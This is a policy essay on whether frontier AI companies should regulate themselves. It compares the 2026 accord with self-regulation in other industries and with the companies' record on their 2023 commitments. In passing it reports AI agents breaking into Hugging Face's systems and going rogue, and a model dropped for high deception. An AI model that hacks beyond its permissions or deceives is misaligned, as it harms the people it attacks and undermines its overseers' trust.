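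Juan Londono, a technology policy analyst at Cato, wants the administration to avoid rigid rules that could stifle AI before people fully understand its benefits. He said in the Washington Examiner that a government that responds to every advance with heavier regulation hardly has a policy. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he called the accord "in many ways a positive step" but thought it left questions unanswered.

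Rules can also protect large companies from smaller rivals. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, an article defending state AI laws, described the cost of compliance as trivial for trillion-dollar companies. That may well be right, but a cost that is trivial for Google could put a start-up out of business.

Legislators know this, which is one reason to put a computing threshold in a bill. The threshold in the FRONTIER Act may be crude, but it exempts almost every start-up. Self-regulation can also protect large companies from competition, since under the accord six of them meet regularly to set standards for the whole field. A newcomer could legally ignore those standards, at least until customers or officials came to expect them.

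### The cost of fifty state regimes

Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, said in March 2026 that companies could not follow a separate framework for each state "and really survive", NEPM reported. Kevin Frazier, a research fellow at the Cato Institute, predicted that if states kept regulating out of fear, the nation's AI hopes would "drown in red tape".

The best-known estimate of this cost is in CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). In it, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, in 40 states. He calculates that a federal law overriding them would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035.

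The smaller part, $39 billion, comes from cheaper procurement. At the 2024 rate, the government would spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. A CCIA report found that workers who use AI were 15 percent more productive. Wagener assumed that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20 percent among these contractors. He multiplied the two percentages to get a 3 percent productivity gain, and assumed that competition would make contractors pass all of it on to the government.

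The larger part, $561 billion, is additional tax revenue. Wagener started from a projection that AI would make the economy 1.5 percent larger by 2035, which Arnon (2025) made in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. He converted this into about $660 billion of extra output in that year, assumed that the Treasury would collect its historical share of 17.3 percent, and added up the revenue over the ten years.

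The 1.5 percent comes from Arnon's comparison of an economy that has generative AI with one that has none. Wagener labelled the first economy "with federal preemption" and used the second as his baseline. He therefore assumed that generative AI would add nothing to the economy if state laws remained, and his $561 billion is the tax on everything it adds. CCIA itself predicts only that adoption would "likely slow significantly". If state laws reduced AI's gains by a fifth, the same method would give about $112 billion.

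Arnon also offered a very preliminary estimate that AI as a whole could cut federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years. CCIA's estimate for one change in the law is therefore larger than its source's estimate for the entire technology. Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), also by Wagener, had estimated the saving at up to $269 billion using other forecasts.

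Fifty sets of rules could still be expensive to follow. A developer might have to build different features for different states, and a company with offices in several states might avoid a tool whose legal status differed between them. But the number of laws is a poor measure of that burden. The Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that favors regulation, counted just over 70 new state AI laws in 2025 at about the same time that CCIA counted 131, according to CFO Dive. The coalition found that the most pressing subjects were deepfakes and chatbot safety, which have little to do with how a company tests a frontier model.

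The best objection to the cost argument is that the alternative to state law may be no law. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, which researches and advocates for marriage and family life, told NPR that Republican states such as Texas, Florida and Utah had led the way in holding technology companies accountable while Congress "essentially fiddled". Defenders reply that they want a federal standard. Fox News' *Johnson says US will win AI race* reported that Johnson called in March 2026 for a "single national framework" that would protect children and avoid a patchwork of state rules. A single standard would address the complaint about cost, but it could be strict or loose, binding or voluntary, so the cost of fifty regimes is not by itself a reason for self-regulation.

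### The contest with China

Johnson told CNN, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us", and Trump said the same day that "who wins AI wins". The argument rests on the assumption that the leader in AI will gain military and economic advantages that are hard to reverse, so even a modest delay could be harmful. The concern that rivals will not slow down applies to countries as well as companies. Fortune observed that no government can credibly restrain its own companies unless China is bound by a comparable commitment.

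But Johnson was arguing against a moratorium, and most proposals for binding rules are much milder. A yearly audit or a duty to report incidents might take up staff time without delaying a model's release. The New York article also points out that China has far more national AI regulation than the United States, and that this has not stopped it from catching up.

A defender could answer that the lead is small enough for minor burdens to add up and matter. This has some merit, but the administration has not acted as if every week were decisive. In June 2026 its export controls took Anthropic's best models off the market for nineteen days, by De Mooy's count. Officials evidently thought some risks justified a delay, so the dispute is about which risks do and who decides.

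### Reputation, customers and lawsuits

On the morning of the accord, Johnson said he hoped the guardrails would be voluntary. *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are 'Voluntary'* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that he told CNBC the companies could see "the handwriting on the wall" and wanted to reassure investors, consumers and the public. Businesses do not want to buy an agent that might break into a supplier's network. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had warned investors of existential risks to humanity in its prospectus, so it had reason to look careful. Jensen Huang of Nvidia also raised the threat of legal liability, arguing that AI labs should be accountable for damage done by their rogue agents.

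These pressures work best when the person harmed is a customer who can see what went wrong. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face could not have protected itself by choosing a different chatbot. Courts usually act after the damage is done, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed thousands of people. A former official of the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks argued in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the accord does not change the companies' commercial incentives to keep testing frontier capabilities.

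The defenders also disagree about lawsuits. Huang treats liability as a reason not to regulate, but CCIA lists it among the burdens that preemption should remove, warning that a single state-level liability risk could freeze an entire category of AI tools. CCIA could reply that it objects only to laws that single out AI and would leave ordinary negligence and fraud law in place. Frazier similarly wants states to keep enforcing existing laws. That position is consistent, but it depends on existing law being able to handle new cases, such as an AI agent that does something no one told it to do.

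### What happened in the chemical industry

AI developers have not been regulating themselves for long, so industries with a longer history of self-regulation are a useful comparison. Of these, the chemical industry has had the effects of its self-regulation measured best.

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, a program that every member had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices but let each company choose its own targets for reducing pollution. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association had expelled nobody by the late 1990s, and a member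 of its board described the approach as persuasion without coercion.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cut pollution faster than non-members. They used the emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated what a facility of a given size would normally emit in each year and branch of the industry, and scored each facility against that estimate. Only 130 firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the facilities.

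Members did not cut emissions faster than non-members. In King and Lenox's first models they improved more slowly, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for lasting differences between firms. Their data are therefore better evidence that the program failed to help than that it did harm. Companies that polluted more than similar companies were also more likely to join, perhaps because membership made them look better.

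Total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Without non-members for comparison, Responsible Care might have looked like a success. King and Lenox allow that the program may have had one indirect benefit. Non-members improved faster after 1990, possibly because the program drew public attention to them.

A later study dealt better with the fact that firms chose whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They predicted whether a plant's owner would join from the circumstances of the owner's other plants, which should not directly affect pollution at the plant in question. They too found no reduction from membership. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants had 7 to 9 percent more toxic air pollution per employee, a difference larger than the industry's usual yearly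 reduction. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), extended the data to 3,278 plants.

Both studies mostly cover the years before Responsible Care had outside checks, so they are weak evidence about the present program. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade group, now reports third-party audits at nearly 1,200 facilities. According to its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024), members' sulphur oxide emissions have fallen 45 percent since 2017, while hazardous air pollutants have risen 2 percent as more facilities reported them. These figures come from the industry and have no comparison group.

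### Nuclear plants and video games

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund entirely. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each station and score it from 1 (best) to 4. INPO shares the lessons with other operators but does not publish the scores. Operators have a financial reason to care about one another's plants because they jointly own the mutual company that insures those plants.

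INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. King and Lenox note that INPO has twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. An INPO inspector therefore has influence that the chemical association's board never had. The political scientist Joseph Rees, on whom King and Lenox rely, judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents and called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". But his evidence is a case study. Every operator belongs to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did in the chemical industry.

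The video game industry had no such regulator, but its promise was easy to check. In 1994, after Senate hearings on violent games, the industry set up a board to rate them by age, and stores promised not to sell games rated M, for players 17 and over, to younger children. The FTC tested this by sending unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds into stores. In 2000, 85 percent bought an M-rated game, compared with 13 percent in the survey published in 2013. By then the Supreme Court had struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors, so the stores were keeping their promise with little threat of legislation.

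Other entertainment businesses did less well under similar voluntary systems. In the 2013 survey, 24 percent of the children were able to buy a ticket to an R-rated film, and 47 percent were able to buy a music CD with a warning label. *Can social media companies engage in self-regulation?* (Turner Lee, 2024), a paper partly funded by a center that promotes industry self-regulation, describes how broadcasters tried to regulate themselves in 1926 and how the resulting chaos led Congress to pass the Radio Act of 1927.

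### Does AI meet the conditions?

These cases suggest that self-regulation works better with few firms, a shared reputation, inspection by peers, and a regulator ready to step in. The game stores succeeded while meeting only some of these conditions, which suggests that a cheap public test can sometimes replace an inspector.

| Condition | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO | Game ratings | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
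|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | No, about 1,500, most of them outside the program | Yes, and all belong | Partly, a few large chains made many of the sales | Yes in the United States, but rivals abroad are outside |
| Shared reputation | Yes, after Bhopal | Yes, after Three Mile Island | Yes, after the Senate hearings | Partly |
| Inspection by peers | No, members graded themselves | Yes | No, but the FTC sent shoppers | No, each company picks its own auditor |
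| Regulator in reserve | Not for the program's codes | Yes, with power to close plants | No, only public pressure | Partly, with no published rules |
| Result | No measurable benefit | Judged a success, without a comparison group | Sales to children fell from 85 to 13 percent of attempts | Too early to measure |

Frontier AI most resembles the nuclear industry in its small number of firms. There are only six signatories, and one of them, Nvidia, is mainly a chip maker. But nuclear operators could share their mistakes partly because regulation limited competition among them. AI companies compete for customers, staff and investors, and a lesson that one of them shares may help a rival release a better model first.

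AI companies share a reputation to some extent. Nash found that trade associations adopt environmental codes where the public thinks an industry lacks self-control, cannot be trusted or is inherently unsafe. American AI companies fit that description after the summer's hacking incidents. Even Musk and Altman, who are hostile rivals, endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. But an AI company can also gain from a competitor's disgrace by marketing itself as the safe choice, which no nuclear operator could do after Three Mile Island. King and Lenox warn that industries protecting their image can work on the perception of a problem instead of the problem itself.

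Under the accord, the companies meet to set standards but don't inspect one another. Demis Hassabis, who stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026, has been working on a standards body that would be a partnership between companies and government. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* objected that such a body would give the companies too much influence over their own oversight, and asked whether antitrust law would allow large competitors to agree on limits together. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often kept trade associations from punishing members who broke a common code, so Congress might have to pass a law before AI companies could police one another effectively.

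The June export controls showed that the government can serve as a backstop to self-regulation. But AI developers face a process with no published criteria, whereas the nuclear commission's licence conditions are public and an operator knows what will get a plant closed. A company that does not know what will bring a shutdown has less reason to fix the right problems, and it may conclude that its relationship with officials matters more than its safety record. De Mooy proposes an approach modelled on the export rules for encryption, which for decades have given companies public thresholds, such as key lengths, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

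## The case against self-regulation

Critics of self-regulation mostly accept that developers know more about AI than officials do, but they object that the companies make money from the products they are judging, and that the United States has already tried this arrangement with social media. Common Dreams (2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster" on the day of the accord. Five days later Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News' *'This Week' Transcript 10-4-26* (2026)).

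Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has argued against self-regulation since at least 2023, when he wrote for Brookings, a Washington think tank, that companies were running the fastest race ever "without a referee". His September 2026 essay, *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, discussed how to get AI labs to make decisions in the public interest. After the accord, he objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the agreement let the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

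Ben Buchanan is harder to dismiss as hostile to the industry because he helped write the 2023 pledge and has consulted for Anthropic. He told Sanger that AI had advanced so fast since the pledge that the need for federal action was even clearer.

### The argument from incentives

The critics' argument about incentives has four premises:

1. The company that judges whether a model is safe enough to release profits from releasing it.
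2. Rivals punish a company that holds back.
3. A company can rewrite its own promise.
4. Outsiders cannot verify that the company is keeping it.

If all four are true, self-regulation will tend to fail when a model is both dangerous and very profitable. This can happen even if everyone is honest, although dishonesty would make it worse.

**Under self-regulation, companies judge risks they profit from.** Wheeler and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, wrote in *The empty national AI policy framework* (Brookings, 2026) that the privacy and misinformation problems of the last two decades resulted from business decisions in which companies kept the savings and pushed the risks onto society.

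A made-up example shows how this could work for AI. Suppose a model would earn its developer $1 billion and has a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion. If lawsuits and lost customers would cost the developer only a tenth of any damage, its expected loss is $500 million, and it makes money by releasing. In general, a developer that cares only about money will release whenever

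B > s × p × H

where B is its profit, p the chance of harm, H the size of the harm and s the share of the harm that it has to bear.

Defenders can reply that the developer doesn't collect all the benefits either. A model might be worth far more to hospitals than they pay for it, so a company that looks only at profit could be too cautious. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Politico in October that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) answered that people like Altman should not be the ones to make that tradeoff.

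Defenders of self-regulation can also say that, because of reputation, developers bear a larger share of the harm from their models than critics assume. OpenAI dropped its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it showed high levels of deception, which suggests that this share is well above zero. But a developer would have to bear nearly all of the harm to take the whole risk into account.

**Competition discourages restraint.** Suppose two developers would both prefer a world in which each spends six more months on testing. Each gains customers by releasing now, whatever the other does, so neither waits. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In a real example from Wheeler's 2023 essay, Microsoft put ChatGPT into its Bing search engine and Google immediately responded with its own chatbot, Bard. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) predicted a "race to the bottom"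 unless all companies had to meet the same enforceable standards. Ramos, in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, notes that the race continued after Elon Musk and hundreds of others called for a pause in 2023.

Amodei accepts that competition has this effect but thinks there is also an opposite one, which he describes as a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

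There is some evidence for this. Altman soon followed Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators with a similar one. But OpenAI's terms were weaker, and admitting a few evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a product. Amodei also concedes that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Defenders could add that the same few companies deal with one another year after year, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round of the game. But cooperation still requires each company to be able to tell whether the others are cheating.

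**Developers can rewrite their own promises.** In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, expects Anthropic to revise Amodei's September proposals whenever they get in its way. He notes that Amodei is not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

Laws do not always last longer than voluntary commitments. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, while the companies' 2023 pledges remained in place. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* also argued in 2023 that the testing and reporting the companies had promised would produce documents that the FTC could use as evidence against them.

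Lina Khan, who ran the FTC for four years, doubts that the agency would now use its powers against AI companies that break their promises. The FTC confirmed a broad inquiry into AI companies the same week that their leaders signed the self-policing accord, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Khan told viewers to take the inquiry with "a huge grain of salt", because the FTC's chairman has said that Trump alone decides what the agency does. Her best guess was that the inquiry is a way to keep political leverage over the companies, but she offered no evidence. If the chairman is right, whether a company is penalized for breaking a promise depends on a president who has praised the companies' "self-policing".

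Writing a promise into law would not entirely solve this problem. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate policy of its own. The company can change its own policy when it likes.

**Outsiders cannot check whether developers keep their promises.** Amodei's proposed solution is to use embedded evaluators, which he calls the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks.

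Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the law requires it and backs the requirement with heavy fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. By his account, Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth of that will eventually apply to work at Anthropic, while one who earns the same will probably be funded by Anthropic's own backers. He thinks the evaluators are likely to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001.

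The evaluators have since shown more independence than Karpf expected. Two months after he wrote, METR reported that Anthropic's public risk report understated how fast the company's work was accelerating, which a captured auditor would be unlikely to do. His complaint about the evaluators' lack of authority still holds, because METR has no legal right of access to Anthropic.

In a paper on AI regulation, Koonin argues that the difficulty of verifying what developers do, and the self-interest of those involved, limit every form of governance. He is partly right, since a statute would not make a model easier to understand or its tests more reliable. But it could give inspectors access that a company cannot withdraw, and punish a company for lying to them.

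Some supporters of self-regulation accept much of this. The Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), by a member of an advisory board to the nuclear industry's inspection institute, recommends that AI companies set up the same kind of peer review. But its author thinks companies in such industries behave well partly because they fear government intervention, and that AI's biggest problem may be that Washington can no longer credibly threaten to intervene. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concluded that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

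### The social media comparison

James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media and technology, compared AI with social media on the day AI companies made their first pledges to the Biden administration in July 2023. His TIME article, *When it Comes to AI, Let's Move Fast and Fix Things*, advised Americans to take the companies' "lip service with a grain of salt". He thought the pledges focused too much on future risks when children were already using chatbots, often without their parents' knowledge. Based on the experience with social media, he expected government to be slow to protect children and industry lobbyists to help keep it slow.

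Khan writes in *Slippery slop*, an article from the week of the accord, that Meta began a series of self-governance measures around 2018 that seemed "more intended to forestall government scrutiny" than to change its behavior. She says jury trials have since revealed that the company was hiding evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers.

Put together, the argument runs:

1. The government left social media platforms to police themselves.
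2. The platforms knew that their products were harming young users.
3. The platforms' promises did not stop the harm.
4. Binding law came only after the business was entrenched.
5. AI developers are in the same position today.
6. Therefore, relying on AI developers' promises will probably lead to serious harm, and the law will come too late to prevent it.

This is an argument by analogy, so its conclusion is at most probable even if every premise is true. The premises can also be tested, each against different kinds of evidence.

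| Premise | What would confirm it | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms policed themselves | No law set safety duties toward teenagers, and courts turned away lawsuits | Regulators enforced real duties, and the harm happened anyway |
| They knew of the harm | Internal research found harm, and executives saw it and kept it quiet | The internal findings were weak, or independent studies find little harm |
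| Promises did not stop it | Outside tests show that promised safety tools failed or that few teenagers used them | Harm fell after voluntary changes, compared with platforms that changed nothing |
| Law came after the business was entrenched | Bills failed while the platforms grew, and the platforms' size then helped them resist | Late laws changed the platforms quickly and at little cost |
| AI is in the same position | Developers know of harms, have few legal duties and gain users faster than lawmakers act | Courts hold developers liable, officials can stop a release, or outsiders can see inside |

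The claim that social media companies knew of the harm combines two claims, that the harm happened and that the companies knew about it. Internal documents can show what executives knew, and a jury can decide whether a product injured a particular teenager, but neither can establish the average effect on millions of users. A company could therefore have hidden alarming research about an effect that later turned out to be small. That would still be a reason not to trust companies to report on themselves, but it would weaken the case that self-regulation did great damage.

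Critics usually take too little care over the timing of social media law. The Los Angeles Times column on the industry's preferred rules lists several technologies that the government regulated only after the damage was obvious. Doctors had identified black lung in coal miners by the mid-nineteenth century, but federal rules on coal dust came in 1969. Congress set up the Securities and Exchange Commission five years after the 1929 crash. If law almost always comes late, the lateness of social media law doesn't show that voluntary promises caused the delay. The critics also need Khan's claim that companies made the promises to put off regulation and succeeded. The best evidence for that claim would be records of what Meta's executives and lobbyists expected from these measures.

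Whether AI is in the same position as social media probably depends on the harm. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described how the White House opposes regulation in public while intervening case by case with individual companies. The government took Anthropic's best models off the market over hacking, which it never did to a social network over teenagers' mental health. The comparison is therefore shaky for hacking, but it is much closer for chatbots that lonely young teenagers talk to every night, since neither the June order nor the accord's four layers deals with children.

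Khan's own legal views also weaken the comparison with social media. She writes that several judges have let lawsuits against AI companies proceed at the initial stage. For years, platforms could defeat many lawsuits by citing Section 230, the 1996 law that generally shields them from liability for what their users post. If AI developers turn out to lack this protection, they face more legal pressure than the platforms did when they were as new.

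### What the critics would do instead

Khan would start by enforcing existing laws. She lists product liability, negligence, consumer protection, public nuisance and the laws against hacking, and she wants state attorneys general to use them if federal agencies won't. When asked whether companies can be liable if they never intended their agents to go rogue, she said that continuing to develop agents in the same way after a pattern of dangerous behavior raises very serious questions. Negligence depends on whether a company took reasonable care, not on what it intended.

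In the formula above, lawsuits raise s, the share of the harm that the developer has to bear. They do this well when a company is hacked or a child is injured, but not when a catastrophe is too large for any company to pay for. Lawsuits can also come too late. California gold miners used jets of water to wash away whole hillsides until a court ended the practice in 1884, in a public nuisance case, without any new legislation. By then the damage to the Sacramento Valley could no longer be avoided.

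Most critics, including Khan, therefore want new duties as well. She suggests mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest AI companies, which she thinks have conflicts of interest when they control a technology, its inputs and its distribution. A break-up might remove those conflicts, but it would also create more rivals and so could make the race worse.

Wheeler and Baer want an expert federal agency. Just Security favors mandatory review before release and notes that Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, had floated vetting models "just like an FDA drug". Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want swift legislation and seats for civil society groups and the people AI affects. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) would take up the companies' own proposal for common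 standards, add government and civil society to the process, and make the results binding. All of this takes time. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, defended the accord as far better than waiting years for an international agreement, and Congress has not been much faster.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, according to the magazine Reason. This is the most direct answer to the race, since no company could gain by going ahead, and no one would have to judge whether a particular model was safe. But it would need verification at least as much as the milder proposals do, because inspectors would have to find forbidden training that a company was trying to hide. Amodei calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might build the technology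 first. That objection would be weaker if China joined the halt.

### When the companies ask for rules

Several of the executives whom the government trusts to regulate themselves have asked it to regulate them instead. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the country needed a new agency to license AI work above a certain scale (Wheeler, *The three challenges of AI regulation*, 2023). In June 2026 Amodei called for "more serious and binding regulation" and said that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

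By July, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all wanted outside testing of frontier models before release and a single body that could restrict dangerous ones, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). According to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, while Hassabis preferred something like FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers with industry funding and federal supervision.

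In November, two months after signing the accord, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that passing laws takes time and that companies should set standards together in the meantime, which is consistent with his having signed.

The executives who ask for regulation may be sincere. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, notes that it is unusual for an industry to ask for rules on itself and to warn that its own products could cause disaster. She thinks this should end the debate over whether government must act. The prisoner's dilemma also makes the executives' sincerity plausible, because a company that wants to slow down but would fall behind if it did so alone has good reason to ask for a rule that binds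 its rivals too.

The other reading is that the executives are asking for rules that suit them. Ramos suspects that Amodei's proposals may be an attempt to head off stricter regulation as public pressure grows. Karpf observes that Amodei wants the government to make everyone carry out the tests and audits that Anthropic already does. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar bias in OpenAI's June blueprint, which specified the preemption of state laws in far more detail than the thresholds, measurements and assessors that a federal system would need.

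Asking for regulation is also less unusual than Baird suggests. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in the Washington Post in 2019 that the internet needed new rules, when Meta was already heavily involved in the self-governance measures that Khan describes.

The best way to tell the readings apart is to look at which burdensome rules an executive supports. Amodei does fairly well on this test. In his November essay, he opposes broad preemption, wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and says that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Altman does less well. He asked for licensing in 2023 but told Politico in October 2026 that he favored a "lighter touch", though he may simply have changed his mind.

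Neither reading gives much support to self-regulation. If the executives are sincere, the people who know the technology best don't think their own promises are enough. If they are not, the companies are trying to shape the law for their own benefit, which is a poor reason to let them write the rules alone. A libertarian could fairly answer that the second reading also counts against new federal rules, since the same companies would lobby over the details. Hassabis's own model gives some basis for that worry. Fortune (2026) reported that one outside analysis of public records had found at least 13 brokerages with troubling histories that should have carried a special label and did not.

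## Whether AI developers have kept their promises

Defenders and critics of self-regulation make opposite predictions about whether companies will keep promises that carry no penalty for breaking them. The 2023 commitments are the best test, because researchers have had time to check them. It is too early to judge the 2026 accord, because its signatories have until December 31 to meet the first deadlines.

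### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the fullest check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, two to seven for each commitment, all taken from the White House's own wording. They scored all 16 signatories on every indicator, giving a company a point only if it had published something showing that it did what the indicator described.

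The researchers counted only what the companies had disclosed by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. They read each company's reports, policies and documentation, and used an AI search tool to find pages they had missed. Two of them scored every case separately and agreed on 363 of the 480. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

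In the published version of the study by Wang and colleagues, the companies' average score was 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored lowest with 13. The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45.

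All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. No company scored the point for helping citizens understand AI.

The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (One of the paper's tables shows an average of 23 percent because it gives Palantir full marks, while the text gives it zero.) Wang and colleagues drew three indicators from the White House text: a secure environment for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and access limited to staff who need it. Anthropic got the first point because it had described its security measures, such as requiring two people to authorize sensitive actions, and the second because its safety framework mentioned an insider risk program. It missed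 the third because the framework discussed tools for managing access without specifically stating that they restricted access to the weights. Its score was therefore 67 percent, the same as OpenAI's and Microsoft's.

Anthropic earned the point for a sentence about its own insider program, and nobody checked whether the program existed or worked. A company that guarded its weights well but told nobody, perhaps to avoid helping thieves, would score zero. A zero also means little for a company that develops few models of its own, or for Meta, which publicly released the weights of its main models. Wang and colleagues accept that secrecy can be good security, but they point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more without much risk.

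The watermarking score of 92 percent is too high because half the companies made no audio or image models and got full marks by default. Leaving out those points lowers the average for all eight commitments only slightly, to about 50 percent.

The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven companies did better because their business practices already fitted the commitments. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies that had joined Responsible Care with those that had not, but every company Wang and colleagues scored had signed. xAI, which never signed, would have been an obvious comparison.

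In July 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the 2023 commitments named that ability. The article quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the companies' safety work. Meta responded that it tested related hacking skills. Wang and colleagues later gave both companies a zero for covering the listed risks, which is consistent with the article's finding.

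Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming, but Transformer cited a Washington Post report that the company had rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o, its leading model in 2024, in one week. A whistleblower told the Post, "We basically failed at the process." A company can evidently publish a good account of testing that some of its own staff thought inadequate.

### Scorecards over several years

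Two other groups score AI companies repeatedly, which gives some idea of the trend. The first is led by academics, mostly at Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, from the data and computing power used in training to how people use the finished model. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025.

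The fall is probably smaller than it looks. Much of the 2024 rise came from a change in method. The researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and many included new information. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators and added companies that disclose little, such as xAI and DeepSeek. But every frontier developer they scored in both years lost points, and some companies stopped publishing information they had published before. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not do so in 2025.

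IBM scored 95, so a company can be very open and stay in business, at least if it sells mainly to other companies. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid a low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. Those developers publish safety tests, but usually without enough detail for others to repeat them.

The second scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), is more directly about safety. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, for the index published in July. They relied on public documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades. Because the institute is a campaign group, its standards may be stricter than those of other reviewers. It also says it cannot verify companies' claims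 and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

In the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety assessment, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article reproduced in *Future of Life Institute AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. By July 2026 Anthropic had a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had a C, and Meta had risen from an F to a D+. Most of that improvement came before the December 2025 edition, which *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced. Since that edition, OpenAI has slipped from a C+ to a C and xAI has fallen from a D to an F, while Anthropic's grade has not changed.

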